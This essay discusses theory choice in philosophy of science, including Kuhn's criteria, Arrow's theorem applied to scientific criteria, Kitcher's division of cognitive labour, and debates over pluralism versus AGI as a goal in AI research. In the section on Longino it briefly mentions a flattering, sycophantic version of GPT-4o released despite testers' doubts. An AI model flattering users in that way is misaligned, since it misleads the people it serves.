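Okasha (2011) points out in *Theory Choice and Social Choice* that Kuhn meant there is no *unique* algorithm for choosing a theory. Two scientists can give simplicity different weights and choose different theories without either being irrational. Kuhn says that scientists rely on "argument and counter-argument" where nobody has a proof. This is very close to Kakas's dialectic, and Kuhn found it in the history of physics and chemistry, the sciences Kakas treats as classical.

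Kakas could answer that Kuhn's five criteria apply to theories and leave out what people do with them. None concerns fairness or safety. It also makes little sense to apply the criteria to most AI research, Biderman and colleagues found, because that research doesn't produce the kind of theories the criteria are meant for.

### Three theories and no best one

Okasha raises a more serious possibility, that no acceptable algorithm exists. He treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories, and applies the economist Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem about voting. *Theory Choice and the Intransitivity of 'Is a Better Theory Than'* (Baumann 2005) gives an example of how the problem can arise.

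| Rank | Explanatory power | Support by data | Simplicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

Suppose the three criteria are equally important and we prefer whichever of two theories wins on most of them. A beats B on explanatory power and simplicity. B beats C on explanatory power and fit with the data. But C beats A on fit with the data and simplicity, so every theory loses to another one.

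Arrow asked whether some cleverer rule could always turn such rankings into one overall ranking. In Okasha's version, the rule has to meet four conditions:

- *Unrestricted domain*: it gives an answer however the criteria rank the theories.
- *Weak Pareto*: if one theory beats another on every criterion, it also ranks higher overall.
- *Independence*: the overall order of two theories depends only on how the criteria rank those two.
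- *Non-dictatorship*: no criterion always gets its way whenever it prefers one theory to another.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all four conditions when there are at least three options. Majority voting fails because it can produce cycles like the one above. Giving two points for each first place and one for each second place avoids cycles, but it violates independence. Suppose two criteria rank the theories A, B, C and the third ranks them B, A, C. A wins with five points to B's four. If C moves up to second place on the third criterion, A and B tie at four points each, although every criterion still ranks A and B in the same order as before.

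Arrow's theorem gives Kakas some support, because a dictator in Arrow's sense is a dominant criterion. If designers have only rankings and insist on the first three conditions, one criterion has to dominate. Kakas is in this position because there is no scale for cognicacy or ethicacy. But the result applies equally to a dialectic scientist who wants to rank every option.

An empiricist might accept a dictator by giving fit with the data strict priority over every other criterion. Okasha objects that data contain errors. If ten measurements lie near a straight line, a curve with ten adjustable terms can pass through all of them exactly, but it also fits the errors and will usually predict the next measurement worse than the line does. So even a scientist who cares only about accurate predictions has a reason not to let fit with the existing data dominate. Very large neural networks are a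 partial exception, since they often fit their training data almost perfectly and still predict well.

Baumann would give up the overall ranking. He concludes that we shouldn't be obsessed with finding a best theory, as long as the ones we choose from are good enough. This is reasonable when a laboratory has to pick one theory to work with. But a laboratory that always moved to the better of two theories would go from A to C to B and back to A forever, spending effort on each move. It therefore also needs a rule for when to stop.

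### Ways out of the theorem

The economist Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's result depends on how little information the rule receives. Rankings don't show how much simpler one theory is than another, and they don't allow a gain on one criterion to be compared with a loss on another. With enough information to make comparisons across criteria, some rules meet all four of Arrow's conditions.

Okasha's example is Bayesian reasoning, which scores each theory by multiplying its probability before the evidence came in by the probability of the evidence if the theory is true.

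| Case | Theory | Probability beforehand | Probability of the evidence | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| 1 | T | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 2 | S | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 2 | T | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.04 |

In both cases S ranks first on one criterion and T on the other, so a rule that uses only rankings has to treat the cases alike. The Bayesian rule picks T in the first case and S in the second because it takes into account how far apart S and T are on each criterion.

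Stegenga, in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, replies that such comparisons are rarely available, and Okasha agrees that they cover only part of science. Fruitfulness, for example, has no natural unit. Where comparisons are possible, many rules pass the test, which brings back Kuhn's original problem of too many acceptable algorithms. Boyer Kassem (2026), in *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*, instead considers grades such as "good" or "poor". A grade carries more information than a rank, provided it means the same thing on every criterion.

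*Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope* (Morreau 2013) gives a different reply. Simplicity belongs to the theories themselves, so if one theory is simpler than another, no experiment will reverse that order. A rule for choosing between them therefore never has to handle the opposite ranking, and Arrow's first condition, an unrestricted domain, is too strong. With seven theories and two criteria, an unrestricted domain contains more than two billion combinations of rankings, but at most 511 of them can occur in Morreau's small model of science.

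Okasha (2015), in *On Arrow's Theorem and Scientific Rationality*, accepts this point but doesn't accept that it removes the threat, because a smaller set of rankings can still cause an impossibility. He reports a partial answer from the economist John Weymark. If there are two criteria, one of them fixed, and no ties, a rule can meet the other three conditions, but among any three theories, a single criterion always decides at least one pair. Morreau himself proves that the impossibility returns if the set of rankings is varied enough and the rule must treat all theories alike. Marcoci and Nguyen (2017), in *Objectivity, Ambiguity, and Theory Choice*, argue that the threat disappears if we take seriously the subjective part that Kuhn gave to individual scientists.

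Sen's solution is the most useful one for designers of AI. The hospital could pick a balanced program because its panel had scored all three criteria on a common scale. Better measurement of understandability and fairness, which is a task for ordinary science, would make it easier to keep one criterion from dominating.

### Keeping rivals alive

Kuhn thought a community might even benefit when its members weigh the criteria differently, because this spreads the risk. Science would suffer if everyone abandoned an old theory at the first sign of trouble, or if nobody took up a new one until it was well supported.

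In *Is Water H₂O?* (2012), the philosopher Hasok Chang argues that a science should deliberately cultivate several "systems of practice", meaning sets of experiments, concepts and calculations that people use together for some purpose. In his view, chemists dropped phlogiston too early. It had explained why metals are alike, and chemists then had no good explanation until they learned about electrons.

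Chang sees two kinds of benefit in having several systems in a field. The first comes from tolerating them, since the field has something to fall back on when one fails, and different systems can serve different aims. The second comes from using them together. Satellite navigation, for example, uses Newton's mechanics for the orbits, quantum physics for the clocks and relativity to correct them. This example is a good reason to doubt that science must always settle on one system. The phlogiston case is harder to judge, because we can't know what the chemists of 1800 would have discovered or neglected if they had kept phlogiston.

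Helen Longino, another philosopher of science, is concerned with how rivals criticise each other. In *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) she argues that evidence supports a theory only with the help of background assumptions. Someone who assumes that men's hunting drove human evolution will see a chipped stone as a hunting tool, while someone who emphasises women's gathering may see a tool for preparing plants. People rarely notice assumptions that everyone around them shares, so objectivity depends on a community that can expose them. Longino sets four requirements:

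- There are public places for criticism.
- The community changes its views in response to criticism.
- Critics and defenders share some standards.
- Members have equal intellectual authority, apart from differences in expertise.

Longino's requirements help explain what went wrong with the flattering version of GPT-4o. OpenAI's testers could voice their doubts, which met her first requirement, but the process didn't meet her second because those doubts didn't change the decision.

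Longino also questions Kuhn's list of criteria. Consistency with accepted theories protects whatever assumptions those theories contain, so she proposes novelty as an alternative, along with other criteria such as usefulness for human needs. This brings social values into the choice of theories, and critics worry that people will then believe what they want to be true. Longino answers that social values already influence the choice, and that open criticism is the best protection against them.

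### Dividing the work

In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher showed mathematically why a community can gain by backing more than one approach. Suppose ten scientists are working on a problem that exactly one of two methods can solve, with a 70 per cent chance that it is method A and 30 per cent that it is method B. Each scientist who tries the right method has a 50 per cent chance of solving the problem, independently of the others.

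| People on A | People on B | Chance that somebody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 69.9% |
| 7 | 3 | 95.7% |
| 6 | 4 | 97.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 96.9% |

If each scientist chooses the method more likely to be right, all ten work on A and the community does badly. Kitcher noticed that selfish motives can help the community even when nobody is trying to. Suppose there is one prize, and everyone using the successful method is equally likely to win it. With all ten on A, each has about a 7 per cent chance of winning. The first to switch to B has a 15 per cent chance, so people will switch until three are on B. The community then has a 95.7 per cent chance of success, which is almost the best possible.

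The result depends on how much each extra person contributes. If neither method could succeed with fewer than eight people, a split of six and four would guarantee failure. Kitcher's model therefore supports pluralism when small groups can make progress, and otherwise supports concentrating people on one method.

### When a decision can't wait

Researchers can keep working with two theories for decades, but a government may have to act this year. In "Science for the Post-Normal Age" (1993), Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz described "post-normal science" for cases where the facts are uncertain, people disagree about values, the stakes are high and the decision is urgent. The name refers to Kuhn's "normal science", in which specialists solve puzzles within an accepted framework.

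Funtowicz and Ravetz would keep ordinary science where it works. An engineer can test a bridge design without holding a public debate. But when experts can't settle the facts and the public has to live with the result, they recommend an "extended peer community", in which the people affected help judge the quality of the evidence. Residents near a factory, for example, may know that it releases smoke only at night, when no inspectors are there.

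Setting the limits on superintelligence that Altman and Brockman propose would be a decision of this kind. The weakness of post-normal science is that it doesn't settle who belongs to the extended community or what to do if its members still disagree at the deadline. The community would then need either a voting rule, to which Arrow's theorem applies, or someone with the authority to decide.

### A plurality of approaches to AI

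Several critics have applied pluralism to AI. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) criticize the vision of a single autonomous intelligence that surpasses people, which they find in the aims of OpenAI, DeepMind and Facebook. They identify three commitments in this vision: measuring success by competition with humans, seeking machines that work without human help, and, in practice, concentrating money and decisions in a few hands.

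Siddarth and colleagues think the first two commitments lead to the third, because a machine seems more impressively autonomous if it contains more resources and fewer people helped make it. Their example is the $1 billion that Microsoft invested through OpenAI in a single year to develop the language model GPT-3, with about 150 employees. They estimate that the ratio of money to staff was roughly the same as at the Soviet state planning agency in 1975.

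Siddarth and colleagues would move funding towards technologies that help people work together, such as Wikipedia and Taiwan's experiments with digital democracy. In one Taiwanese project, people vote on each other's statements about a policy, and a program finds the statements that opposing groups both accept. Their proposal resembles Kakas's co-intelligence, but they describe working examples.

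Their economic evidence is weaker than their political argument. They say that the focus on human-surpassing AI is already slowing productivity growth, but the slowdown they describe began in the 1970s. They also cite research showing that since the late 1980s technology has replaced workers faster than it has created new tasks for them. That is a good reason to worry about automation, but ordinary machines and software did most of the replacing. Their charge that the vision is unproductive has also become harder to defend, because systems from the laboratories they criticised, or from close competitors, now prove famous theorems and complete a large share of test freelance projects.

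The concern about concentration has held up much better, although concentration may have a simpler cause than they suggest. Training a leading model is so expensive that few organisations can afford it, whatever their views on autonomy.

### General intelligence as a guiding goal

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, make a narrower case. They argue that the goal of artificial general intelligence aggravates six existing problems:

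- Researchers use the same word for different aims, so they seem to agree when they don't.
- A vague goal leads to experiments that can't clearly fail.
- Choices that involve values look purely technical.
- Money, fashion or luck decides which goals people pursue.
- Calling a system "general" lets developers put off deciding what it is for.
- The people affected, and experts from other fields, have little say.

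OpenAI's two standards for AGI illustrate the first problem. Its public definition is a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. According to press reports that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues cite, its agreement with Microsoft instead required systems that could generate at least $100 billion in profits. A company could meet either standard without meeting the other.

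Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, give an example of the second. Other researchers had read the locations of places from a language model's internal activity, and some people took this as evidence that the model had learned a map of the world. Altmeyer and colleagues recovered a rough map from a small, untrained network. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since they gave their network noisy coordinates, while the language model received only place names and must have learned the locations from text. But they are right that finding a map inside a model is not evidence of general intelligence.

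Blili-Hamelin and colleagues recommend many specific goals, chosen by a wider group of people. They consider the reply that researchers should define AGI better, for instance by levels like those for self-driving cars, and admit that this might work. They reject it partly because a single unifying vision conflicts with pluralism. This begs the question, because a defender of AGI denies that pluralism is better. Their point about hype is more convincing, since a careful definition in a research paper won't stop companies and journalists from using the term loosely.

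If the field still wants one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This is at least as vague as AGI, and OpenAI already promises in its mission statement that AGI "benefits all of humanity". Specific goals are also vulnerable to Goodhart's law, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves complain about the chase for top benchmark scores. Having many specific goals reduces this danger but doesn't remove it.

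### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson" (2019) gives the best-known argument for concentrating on general methods. Sutton says that over seventy years of AI, researchers repeatedly tried to build their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power did much better in the end. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. Sutton describes the same pattern in Go, speech recognition and computer vision.

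Language models have since strengthened this argument. One general method, applied on a huge scale, has overtaken specialised programs for translation, summarising and many other tasks. If funders in 2019 had divided the money equally among every approach with a respectable following, progress would very probably have been slower.

But the lesson is about methods, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues are mainly concerned with goals. A hospital can use a general learning method to find cancers without wanting a machine that outdoes people at everything. Different groups can also adapt the same large model, so they can pursue different goals without each training their own.

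The history of AI also supports continuing to pursue minority approaches. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues point out that most of the field neglected deep learning, the method behind today's models, for decades. A few groups persisted, and chips built for other purposes later made it practical. Concentrating on deep learning then produced rapid progress, but researchers knew to do so only because some of them had refused to join the previous consensus. Even supporters of general methods disagree about the next step. Sutton argued in a 2025 interview that machines should learn from their own experience, and that language models are the wrong basis for this.

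A second reply to pluralism is that a shared goal coordinates research. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept that strong agreement may be crucial in some cases, such as the climate crisis, but think a research field shouldn't assume it needs such agreement. The ImageNet competition, which began in 2010, shows how useful a shared goal can be. Its entrants all tried to label the same photographs, and in 2012 a neural network cut the best error rate from about 26 to 15 per cent. Because everyone had taken the same test, the result quickly persuaded people who had doubted neural networks. But this was the specific kind of goal that Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want, since competitors could share it without agreeing about general intelligence.

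### When to drop a line of work

Pluralists also need a way to decide when to stop funding an approach, because money spent on a hopeless one isn't available for a promising one. The philosopher Imre Lakatos suggested judging a research programme by whether it keeps predicting new facts or only explains away its failures. Paul Feyerabend objected that this test is no help without a time limit, since a failing programme may recover. Neural networks went out of fashion around 1970 and again in the 1990s, and a strict ten-year limit could have ended the work that led to today's systems.

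Kitcher's model suggests a better rule, which is to reduce support for an approach gradually as its prospects get worse. Suppose new evidence cuts the chance that method B is the right one from 30 per cent to 1 per cent. The best division of the ten scientists is then eight on A and two on B. A ninth person on A would add less than 0.2 percentage points to the chance of success, while the second person on B adds 0.25. The exact numbers depend on the invented probabilities, and real funders can only guess at the real ones. But the rule is easy to follow when two people with modest equipment can keep an approach going. It is much harder to apply to an approach that needs an enormous training run before anyone can tell whether it works.
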